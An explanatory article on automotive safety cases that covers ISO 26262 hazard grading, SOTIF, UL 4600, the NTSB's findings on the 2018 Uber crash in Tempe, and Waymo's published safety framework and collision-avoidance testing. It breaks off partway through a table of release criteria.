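# Safety cases for automated vehicles: ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600

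## ISO 26262 and the safety case for cars with drivers, 2011 to 2018

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers assemble it while they develop a product, so that an assessor from outside the project can check their reasoning as well as their test results. The idea became established in road vehicles with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Both editions assume a human driver. Two later standards cover what ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, and UL 4600 addresses the safety case for a vehicle without a driver.

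Every safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety Case*, a glossary entry by the engineering software maker itemis, gives an example about brakes. The claim is that a car's developers have achieved the safety goal "avoid unintended braking". The argument is that they derived requirements from this goal, then implemented and verified all of them. The evidence would be the test reports and design analyses for each requirement. Dardar, Gallina and colleagues repeat a rule of the field in *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262*, that a safety case is unfounded without evidence and unexplained without an argument.

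Safety cases came from other industries, where they followed major accidents such as the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, both in 1988. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) links these accidents to substandard safety documentation. Those industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes, but according to Kelly's *Safety Cases* (2011), they lacked a systematic examination of safety and a way to communicate it to a regulator.

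### What the standard covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safety case does not show that a car is harmless. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when people would judge it unacceptable in the context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit and tests cannot measure societal moral concepts, so the standard replaces the judgement with a procedure. Engineers grade each hazard, apply safety measures to match the grade, and argue that the residual risk, the risk that remains, is reasonable.

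Functional safety concerns only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software. The first edition of ISO 26262 applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and the second added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles. Fire, electric shock and similar hazards fall outside the scope unless a malfunction directly causes them. The scope of the 2011 edition, as published by the British standards body BSI, also excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

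Because of that last exclusion, ISO 26262 oddly covers some events but not others that are just as dangerous. It applies when a car brakes hard on an empty road because a short circuit has corrupted the radar signal, but has no grade for the same braking when a working radar mistakes a steel bridge for a stationary lorry. This division was tolerable for the cars of 2011, in which electronics mostly assisted a person who was watching the road.

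### From hazard to ASIL

The analysis begins with the "item", the system or group of systems that carries out a vehicle function, such as braking. Engineers list the ways the item could malfunction and pair each resulting hazard with the situations in which it could occur. They call each pair a hazardous event. A false brake command in a car park and the same command on a motorway are therefore separate events, and the engineers rate each on three scales.

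| Scale | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light to moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very low probability of the situation | Low | Medium | High |
| Controllability (C) | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | – |

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Part 3 of the standard gives rough percentages as guidance. An event is C1 if more than 99 per cent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, and C3 if fewer than 90 per cent could. Each scale also has a class 0, for events that cause no injury, situations too improbable to consider, or hazards that people can generally control. An event rated 0 on any scale needs no safety grade.

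The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least stringent, to D. ISO prints the results as a lookup table, which matches the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, and ordinary good practice suffices. Of the 36 possible combinations, only one gives D and half give no ASIL.

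Unintended hard braking at motorway speed may cause the vehicle behind to strike the car fast enough to kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. If the braking is too sudden for most drivers to cope with, controllability is C3, the sum is 10, and the event is ASIL D. If trials with ordinary drivers show that more than 90% but fewer than 99% of them can avoid the collision, controllability becomes C2 and the grade falls to ASIL C, although the fault, the road and the possible injuries are the same.

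Under Part 2 of the second edition (ISO, 2018), the ASIL determines who may review the safety case. For ASIL A or B, the reviewer can be any competent person who did not write it. For ASIL C, the reviewer must come from outside the authors' team, and for ASIL D, from outside their department, with independent management, resources and release authority. The hazard analysis needs a reviewer with this highest degree of independence whatever ASIL it produces. This is sensible, because a rating that is too low relaxes nearly all the requirements that follow. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues base the claim that an ASIL is correct on three further claims, all of which must hold, that the engineers correctly estimated severity, exposure and controllability.

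After assigning the grade, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle. Here the goal, which carries ASIL D, might be that the car shall never brake harder than a set limit unless the driver or a properly working function demands it. The engineers then write functional safety requirements, which describe the necessary behaviour without fixing the technology. In this case, the car must detect a false brake command and cancel it before the deceleration becomes dangerous. Technical safety requirements specify how the car does this, perhaps with two independent sensors, a comparison between them and a deadline for cutting off the command when they disagree. The engineers then set further requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software.

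Testing follows the same path upwards. In a fault-injection test, engineers feed a false signal into the system and time its response. Track tests then show whether the complete car stays below the braking limit. The safety case connects these results to the claim that unintended braking poses no unreasonable risk. Its argument is that drivers can cope with any braking below the limit and that the requirements, taken together, keep the car below it. Its evidence is the driver trials, fault analyses and test reports.

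### Documents or an argument

Each of these steps produces a document, which ISO calls a "work product". Part 2 of the 2011 edition directed companies to develop a safety case that "should progressively compile the work products". Engineers disagreed over whether the compiled documents were the safety case or only the material for one.

Both readings appear in an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in February 2014. Senden (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, held that the collection of work products was the safety case and that ISO 26262 did not require anyone to develop a safety argument. Patrick Graydon, a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, replied that a company without an argument did not conform to the standard. He cited Part 1 of the same edition, which defined a safety case as an argument that an item's safety requirements are complete and that the evidence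 satisfies them, and Part 2, which made those definitions binding. He also cited Part 10, a guideline, which describes communicating an argument as the main purpose of a safety case.

Senden replied that Part 10 had existed only as a draft. Bridal, a functional safety engineer at Volvo, pointed out in *Safety Case Standards and Experience* (2014) that ISO had in fact released it in 2012, a year after the other parts. Senden's stronger point was that the 2011 definition required only an argument that the requirements were complete and met, which is less than an argument that the product is reasonably safe. He added that the standard prescribed the documents in such detail that any argument was already "pretty much set".

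Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, had already drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. The group of nine, most of them from car makers, suppliers and engineering firms, agreed that all compliant products share one implicit argument, which runs from hazards through safety goals and requirements to tests. Writing out this shared argument gains little. They wanted companies to write down why each step holds for their own product, such as why meeting a particular safety goal makes a particular risk reasonable in that car. Robert Palin, one of the nine, and other colleagues had also called in 2011 for an explicit argument about the product.

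One worked example considers unintended acceleration in an electric car manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. The event is rated S2, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The safety goal sets a threshold rather than forbidding all unintended acceleration. Acceleration shall not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. An excess of that size adds 5.4 km/h in a second and carries the car an extra 75 centimetres. To meet the goal, the controller compares two independent pedal sensors and checks its own torque request against the pedal position, while the power inverter compares the power it delivers with the torque the controller requested. If any check finds an error, the system limits the torque to a fixed safe value.

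A file of work products could show that all this equipment functions and still not explain the threshold. Birch and colleagues explain that below the threshold, the driver can slow and stop the car before it reaches the pedestrian. The fault can still occur, but the driver can control its effects. When this reasoning is written down, an assessor can question the number, ask for trials with real drivers, or point to a situation in which it would be too high. In the experience of Birch and colleagues, such reasoning was usually unwritten, and assessors spent long assessments searching documents and interviewing staff to find it. This evidence is practitioner testimony rather than a survey, but it comes from manufacturers, suppliers and assessors.

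Dardar and colleagues found something similar at the Swedish truck maker Scania, where they tried to build parts of a safety case for a fuel gauge. A gauge that fails to warn of an empty tank can leave a truck without power in heavy traffic. Scania had plenty of evidence, including simulations, test reports and a failure analysis, but it had no ASIL ratings, safety goals or trail from hazards to requirements, so the researchers had to add them. They also noticed that one document can support two different claims. Its existence shows that somebody carried out a required activity, but a reviewer has to read its contents, not just check that the file is complete, to see whether they show that the activity reduced a risk.

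The simpler reading has some merit. The prescribed process embodies a good deal of engineering experience, and for a familiar system, explaining why the process works may only make the safety case longer. Birch and colleagues themselves complain of bulky safety cases that restate the standard in other words. Chowdhury and colleagues found that 218 of the 349 core requirements in ISO 26262, or 63 per cent, were sequences of process steps that they could convert directly into chains of claims. But claims of this kind, such as "Functional safety concept is verified", state only that a step took place and cannot show that a threshold is wrong.

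In the second edition, ISO settled the question of wording by defining a safety case as an "argument that functional safety is achieved", with evidence compiled from the work products. Part 2 requires a safety case "in order to provide the argument", with the compiled documents supporting it. This also answers much of Senden's second objection, since the top claim is now functional safety itself rather than the completeness of a list of requirements. The change had less effect on practice. In a note on audits, ISO still accepts compliance with all the corresponding requirements as sufficient reason to consider an objective achieved. In its 2025 presentation *Evolution of Functional Safety*, the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA still reported "tick box" mentalities.

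### When nobody is driving

A thin argument could be enough for a conventional car because developers had decades of experience with similar brakes and drivers. They have no such history for automated vehicles. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that consolidating evidence from the usual safety activities is no longer enough to release an automated vehicle, and that developers need a coherent argument whose assumptions they can keep checking in operation. Controllability is one of the first assumptions to check.

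ISO defines controllability by the timely reactions of "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the 2018 definition as if it named only the driver. The slip matters because some controllability remains without a driver, since a pedestrian can still step back from the car and the motorist behind it can still brake. But a driverless car lacks the person with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, who was in the best position to correct a fault.

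With no driver to control the vehicle, an analyst can rate most events C3. The classification still works, and an event at S3 and E4 that an attentive driver would have kept at C1 rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. A higher grade requires more rigorous development, which makes faults rarer or easier to contain, but it does not replace the driver when a fault occurs. Some of the standard's remedies also assume a driver. Under the 2018 definitions, a device can qualify as a safety mechanism by alerting a driver who then controls the effect of the failure, and ISO gives "switched-off mode" as an example of a safe state. Both suit cruise control, where a chime sounds, the system disengages and a human carries on. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, cannot simply switch itself off at motorway speed. The 2018 vocabulary includes "emergency operation",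 which keeps a vehicle safe after a fault until it reaches a safe state, but without a driver the safety case has to show that the vehicle can reach that state by itself.

Without a driver, the electric car among the pedestrians would also need a new argument, even though its sensors would work as before and its tests would give the same results. The acceleration limit of 1.5 metres per second squared was acceptable only because a driver would notice the surge and brake.

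ISO is working on a third edition, which HORIBA MIRA expected in late 2027. According to *Road vehicles*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, the project on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024. Shinde and colleagues, half of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose supplementing controllability with two measures. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a fallback system and reach a safe condition before a fault can cause a hazardous event. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before committing to a response. The proposal grades transferability from T0 to T3, and compares the grade claimed for the design with the grade supported by tests in a particular setting. The two may differ, for example, where a blocked hard shoulder prevents the vehicle from pulling over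 as planned.

The comparison is useful, but transferability fits awkwardly into the ASIL calculation. Rivett (2018) explains in *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* that an ASIL reflects the unmitigated risk, which is the risk before engineers add safety mechanisms. The ASIL then determines how carefully they must build those mechanisms. A human driver could count towards controllability because the driver was not part of the item, but a fallback computer usually is part of it. If the computer's expected performance lowers the ASIL, the standard also requires less rigour in developing that computer. Developers can avoid this circularity by rating the hazard without the fallback and later presenting the fallback's measured performance as evidence in the safety case.

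## SOTIF and UL 4600: hazards without faults and vehicles without drivers, 2018 to 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber's own automated driving system (ADS) was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, while an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. The car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

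| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
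| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new, even if it was a person walking steadily across the road. The software also assigned typical goals to each class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably continue along it, and it treated an unknown object, which had no goal, as stationary. Pedestrians had the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. The software could predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

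When the ADS finally predicted a collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) with about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of more than 8 metres per second squared, and Uber had limited automated braking to 7. Uber had also programmed the ADS to suppress braking for one second in an emergency like this, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to act, but the car did not alert her when that second began. After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and steered too late. The brakes could have stopped the car in time, at a steady deceleration of a little over 4 metres per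 second squared, if the software had predicted the crossing 2.5 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO was already preparing a standard for hazards of this kind. In January 2019 it published a preliminary specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), meant mainly for driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking. The full standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), followed in June 2022, extending the scope to all levels of automation and adding a clause on monitoring vehicles after release. Engineers call both the subject and the standard SOTIF, after the title.

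SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can cause a hazard even when nothing has broken. It does so only when a triggering condition, some feature of the driving situation, activates it.

The Tempe software had insufficiencies of both specification and performance. Uber's specification did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it made the software discard an object's past movements whenever the object's classification changed. The unstable classification was a performance limitation. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road mid-block. The insufficiencies were much more dangerous together, because the unstable classification would have mattered less if the software had kept a record of her earlier positions.

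All of these could be called design faults, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies can be read as systematic faults. But ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and deals with departures from it, and Uber's software was working as designed when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. ISO treats a supervisor's inattention, such as the operator's phone use, as "indirect misuse", which does not cause the hazardous behaviour but removes a chance to control it. Developers have to consider such misuse when it is reasonably foreseeable.

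### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. At the start of a project, both hazardous areas, known and unknown, may be too large. The developers must shrink them and argue at the end that what remains is small enough. As the hazardous areas shrink, the area of known scenarios that the system handles safely grows. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous need no work.

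Developers can reduce a known hazard by improving sensors or algorithms, by restricting where and how the function operates, or, if the car has a driver, by handing over control. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking radar that mistakes manhole covers and drinks cans for obstacles. The developers limit how hard or how long the system may brake, so that a false alarm is less likely to cause a serious rear-end collision, and then test the known triggers again. They eliminate all of the triggers except a moving drinks can, which they accept because it is so rare. But if a particular structure makes a car brake excessively every time, the risk can be unacceptable even though the fleet as a whole seldom encounters such structures.

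Unknown hazards are harder, because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Developers search for them with long road trials, fleet tests and simulations with randomised inputs, such as flipped camera images or false radar echoes. ISO suggests seeking out conditions that are rare in normal driving, including the long shadows of a line of lorries and the snow thrown up by a plough. It also suggests telling test drivers that they are evaluating the sound system, so that they drive naturally. When a search exposes a hazardous scenario, the scenario becomes known and developers can work on it.

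The general scenario in Tempe was already known. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing in mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. Beside the crash site, the central reservation had brickwork that looked like a footpath and four signs forbidding people to cross. It is less clear whether anyone at Uber knew that the system could switch back and forth between classifications of a person with a bicycle for several seconds. A team could therefore have listed "pedestrian crosses in mid-block" as a known scenario and still have missed the version that killed Herzberg, so the size of the unknown area depends partly on how much detail developers use to describe known scenarios.

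### How many miles are enough

To decide when to stop, developers need an acceptance criterion, the test that residual risk must meet to count as reasonable, such as no more than one accident of a given type per set number of kilometres. They then derive a validation target, which they can measure to argue that the criterion is met, such as a fixed number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) reports that developers rely heavily on fatality databases and studies of ordinary driving to set the criterion. ISO also accepts a rationale such as the French principle that a new system should be "globally at least as good" as existing ones, which means a developer may accept a higher risk from one hazard if reductions elsewhere compensate for it.

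For emergency braking, ISO's criterion is that drivers should face no greater risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without the system. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions, and a simulation of cars following one another gives the share of false activations that would cause one. If collisions occur once every 10 million kilometres and one false activation in 20 causes a collision, false activations may occur no more than once every 500,000 kilometres (10 million divided by 20), a distance that a test fleet can cover many times.

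Driverless cars rarely allow such a convenient substitute for the harm itself, particularly when the claim concerns deaths. Take a claim that fatal crashes occur less than once per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λn). To reject a rate as high as λ with 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

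e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 × 100 million = 300 million miles.

The same formula appears in ISO's 2019 specification. A fleet of 200 cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 30 years to drive the required 300 million miles without a death. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Driving 100 million miles without a death gives only 63 per cent confidence.

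Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even if it had done so without a fatal failure or any help from an operator, Uber could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of fatal failures was below about one in 190,000 miles.

ISO recognises that the required distance can be impractical and lets developers replace some road miles with simulation and knowledge from similar systems. Simulation is a valid substitute only if it reproduces the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. Uber's system, for example, could have driven any number of successful miles in a simulator where pedestrians always used crosswalks, without being tested on a pedestrian crossing elsewhere.

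The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the 300 million miles. After the crash, Uber changed its software to remember an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. That is good evidence about one scenario, but the change also altered predictions about every other road user whose classification was unstable, and the miles driven before the change did not test those new predictions. ISO expects developers to retest whatever a change affects, including the triggering conditions they have already found. It lets them narrow the tests if they can justify it, but does not specify how many of the old miles still count.

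*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to give partial credit for evidence gathered before a change in driving conditions. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor states how confident she is that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with her assumptions and the winter and summer results. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable.

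This is better than counting all the old evidence or none of it, but the software in the example doesn't change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that updates also put old evidence in doubt, but leave them to future work, although they build on earlier studies of replacing a system with one thought to be better. The 90 per cent would be hard to justify for an update, because there are no records that show a retrained model has no new weaknesses in the way that weather records can show summer has less rain.

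### UL 4600 and the whole argument

Miles driven can support only part of the safety case for a driverless car, and SOTIF covers only some of the car's hazards. UL 4600 sets requirements for the complete safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation best known for certifying the safety of consumer products, published it on 1 April 2020. An assessor uses the 281-page document to judge the quality of the developer's argument that the vehicle is safe. It does not prescribe technology or tests, though Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* pointed out that readers familiar with UL's certificates might expect it to.

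Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with UL to develop UL 4600. He also co-founded Edge Case Research, which sold tools and services for testing automated vehicles and validating their safety, according to The Robot Report. He therefore had a commercial interest in the kind of work the standard requires, but he did not control the text alone. UL credits a technical panel and other stakeholders with the first edition.

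UL has revised the standard twice. The second edition, in March 2022, changed the requirements on safety cases, risk, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand. The third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added coverage of self-driving lorries and was still the latest edition in August 2026. Two newer ISO documents cover related topics. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a complete ADS, and on building its safety case.

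The core of UL 4600 is its long lists of topics, called prompts, that a safety case has to address. They range from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of passengers who cannot drive. Some prompts are mandatory, while a developer may set others aside with a written reason. The lists record what earlier projects overlooked, but they cannot be complete, and UL expects design teams to add whatever their vehicle and operational design domain (ODD) require. The ODD is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work.

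A developer must first assess its own safety case against UL 4600, and then an assessor independent of the development team must examine it. The safety case must also remain true after release, so the standard requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in operation. For the claim that the car reliably tracks crossing pedestrians, an indicator might count how often a pedestrian's classification changes in the last few seconds before the car passes. A count above the threshold contradicts the claim even if the car has hit nobody, so the developer can detect a problem far sooner than with a fatality rate. After an incident or a breached threshold, the developer must find and correct the faulty part of the argument as well as repair the car.

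UL 4600 would not strictly have applied to the trip in Tempe, because it is written for vehicles that no human supervises. It would apply to the driverless car that Uber was trying to build, and its approach is still useful for examining the test programme. Uber had limited testing by route, speed and weather, but NTSB investigators found nothing in the software that anticipated jaywalking. A safety case that had to justify its list of road users and their behaviour would have made that omission visible to an assessor.

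The larger problem was that three of Uber's decisions relied on a single operator to notice hazards in time. Uber suppressed emergency braking to avoid dangerous false alarms, switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance system because the two sets of radar might interfere, and reduced the crew from two operators to one. Each decision had a reason, but a written argument for the test programme's safety would have rested on the claim that the remaining operator would notice a hazard in time. Uber could have checked this, since a camera recorded its operators, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed their behaviour. According to Fortune, Uber also had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division.

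An independent assessor could have asked for evidence that operators stayed attentive and asked how long they needed to react when the car gave no warning. But a safety case might have cited only the operators' training, and its value would then have depended on whether the assessor accepted training as evidence of attention.

### No pass mark

The main objection to UL 4600 is that it has no pass mark for performance on the road. It sets no maximum crash rate and requires no driving test, so two companies could conform while accepting quite different levels of risk. A well-organised argument could also make a mediocre car look safer than it is. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

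When the standard was published, Koopman replied, "We're not standardizing the product". The standard was meant to make developers explain their claims in a form that others could examine, whatever technology they used. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) added that no single number could define "safe enough", because any comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers, when and where. Koopman and Widen (2024) pointed to harms that a crash rate leaves out, such as robotaxis obstructing emergency crews.

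The mileage calculation partly supports this reply. A pass mark for deaths would be nearly impossible to test before release, and one for minor collisions might reward a car that avoids scrapes but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian. But if UL does not choose a number, someone else has to. Under UL 4600 that is the developer, who must justify the choice to an assessor but does not need a regulator's agreement. The developer may also ignore the standard, because conformance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Koopman himself called the question of who decides, and on what data, the leading ethical issue in deployment. Waymo, which has drawn on these standards, had to set its own criteria before carrying passengers without a driver.

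## What Waymo has published about its safety case, 2020 to 2025

Waymo opened a driverless ride-hailing service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, on 8 October 2020. Later that month, it published *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, which introduced two papers on the service's safety.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported every collision and minor contact in 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a trained operator on board and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. When an operator had taken control, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any contact the simulation predicted. The driverless miles were far too few to support a claim about deaths, which would take about 300 million miles, so Waymo needed other kinds of evidence. A second paper described where it got that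 evidence.

### The 2020 framework

Waymo (2020) divided its safety work into three layers. The hardware layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Since no driver can take over after a fault, Waymo specified redundant brakes and steering, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. The behavioural layer covers how the software drives. Waymo tested it in individual scenarios and in "simulated deployments", in which engineers run new software on recordings of earlier drives and compare the predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. The operations layer covers running the fleet, including remote staff who can advise a car but do not steer it.

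Waymo used ideas from the ISO standards without committing to follow them. It called ISO 26262 "not a perfect fit", partly because analysing one item at a time can miss hazards that arise when systems interact. Its analyses were "consistent with, but not dependent on" SOTIF, which was then a preliminary specification.

Waymo considered no single method sufficient. Before a release, staff examined the results of all the methods in a set order and then applied engineering judgement. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams decided the most important questions. The paper explained where Waymo's evidence came from and who weighed it, but it did not set out an argument from that evidence to the claim that the service was safe.

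### From methods to an argument

Waymo described the structure of that argument three years later in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk across the whole driverless service, so the safety case has to cover dispatching, remote assistance and roadside assistance as well as the car.

This claim covers three kinds of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the platform's design, such as a blind spot caused by where a sensor is placed. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from the service's surroundings, such as a malicious person gaining access to a vehicle. The categories overlap, and a hazard from one category can have a remedy in another. For example, engineers might deal with a blind spot by moving the sensor or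 by making the car slow down wherever its view is blocked.

Each kind of hazard needs its own acceptance criteria. For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues set out five dimensions that the criteria must together cover. The table also shows how much of each dimension collision avoidance testing covers. This method examines how the software responds when someone else creates an emergency.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Coverage by collision avoidance testing |
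|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Minor to fatal harm | Low to high, with weaker evidence at the high end |
| Conflict role | Starting a conflict or responding to one | Responding only |
| Behavioural capability | Obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts, avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions only |
| Functionality status | Working normally or with a fault | Working normally only |
| Level of aggregation | Single events or results over many events | Results over many events only |

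The last dimension matters because a car can have a low average rate of harm and still fail every time it meets a particular rare situation, a point also made in the SOTIF standard. But individual events cannot show how often the whole fleet causes harm.

Waymo then assesses whether the case is credible. For the argument, its staff ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim. For the evidence, they ask how rigorous each method that produced it was and whether the tests covered a broad and representative set of conditions. They also check that employees follow the processes the safety case describes.

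For every method, the safety case must support two subclaims: that the acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Separating them is useful because a car can easily pass a test that is too lenient. The separation also addresses a complaint by Birch and colleagues that companies rarely wrote down why a safety threshold was right for their product.

### Testing against an attentive driver

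*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo puts its software and a model of a human driver into the same simulated emergencies and compares the outcomes. The model represents a sober driver who always watches the conflict as it develops. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it was responding to another road user's mistake.

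The model has another advantage over a person. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, whereas a person has to choose one action. But Waymo also sets the model's reaction time, and a longer one makes the test easier to pass. Waymo uses a shorter reaction time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

To prepare for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo's engineers started with the scenarios they had used for the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. Test cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, so the engineers added scenarios such as a person breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. They staged many of the scenes on a test track, recorded the sensor data, and altered positions or speeds in simulation to make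 a collision more likely.

They sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. A good record with cars could not make up for a poor one with pedestrians. Within a group, however, the software could do worse than the model in some scenarios if it did better in others.

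The evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins before each launch, and requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occur there. This is good evidence that the simulator does not underestimate collisions in those scenarios, but track tests with mannequins cannot cover high-speed conflicts between vehicles.

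Waymo also checked its choice of scenarios by reviewing 419 collisions that it had simulated after test drivers took control on public roads. Of these, 106, or 25 per cent, matched no scenario in the existing collection, and 46 of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Most events were already covered, as Kusano and colleagues stress, but a quarter is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing. It suggests that the area ISO calls unknown and hazardous was still sizeable shortly before the launch.

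The method leaves out conflicts that the Waymo car starts, sensor failures and other faults, and second collisions, such as hitting a car in the next lane after a swerve. The result is not a predicted crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. Waymo relies on other methods to cover these gaps.

The engineers also limit the number of emergencies in the collection that the model would easily escape, since these do little to separate good drivers from poor ones. The Tempe crash might have been one of these emergencies. An automated system can fail in situations that an attentive person finds easy, and Waymo relies mostly on hazard analysis and simulated deployments to find those failures.

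### Twelve criteria for a release

Collision avoidance testing is one of twelve criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Waymo applies them before it releases new software, adds a type of vehicle or expands into new conditions. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers assess |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Completion of the hazard analyses and the safety requirements that follow from them |
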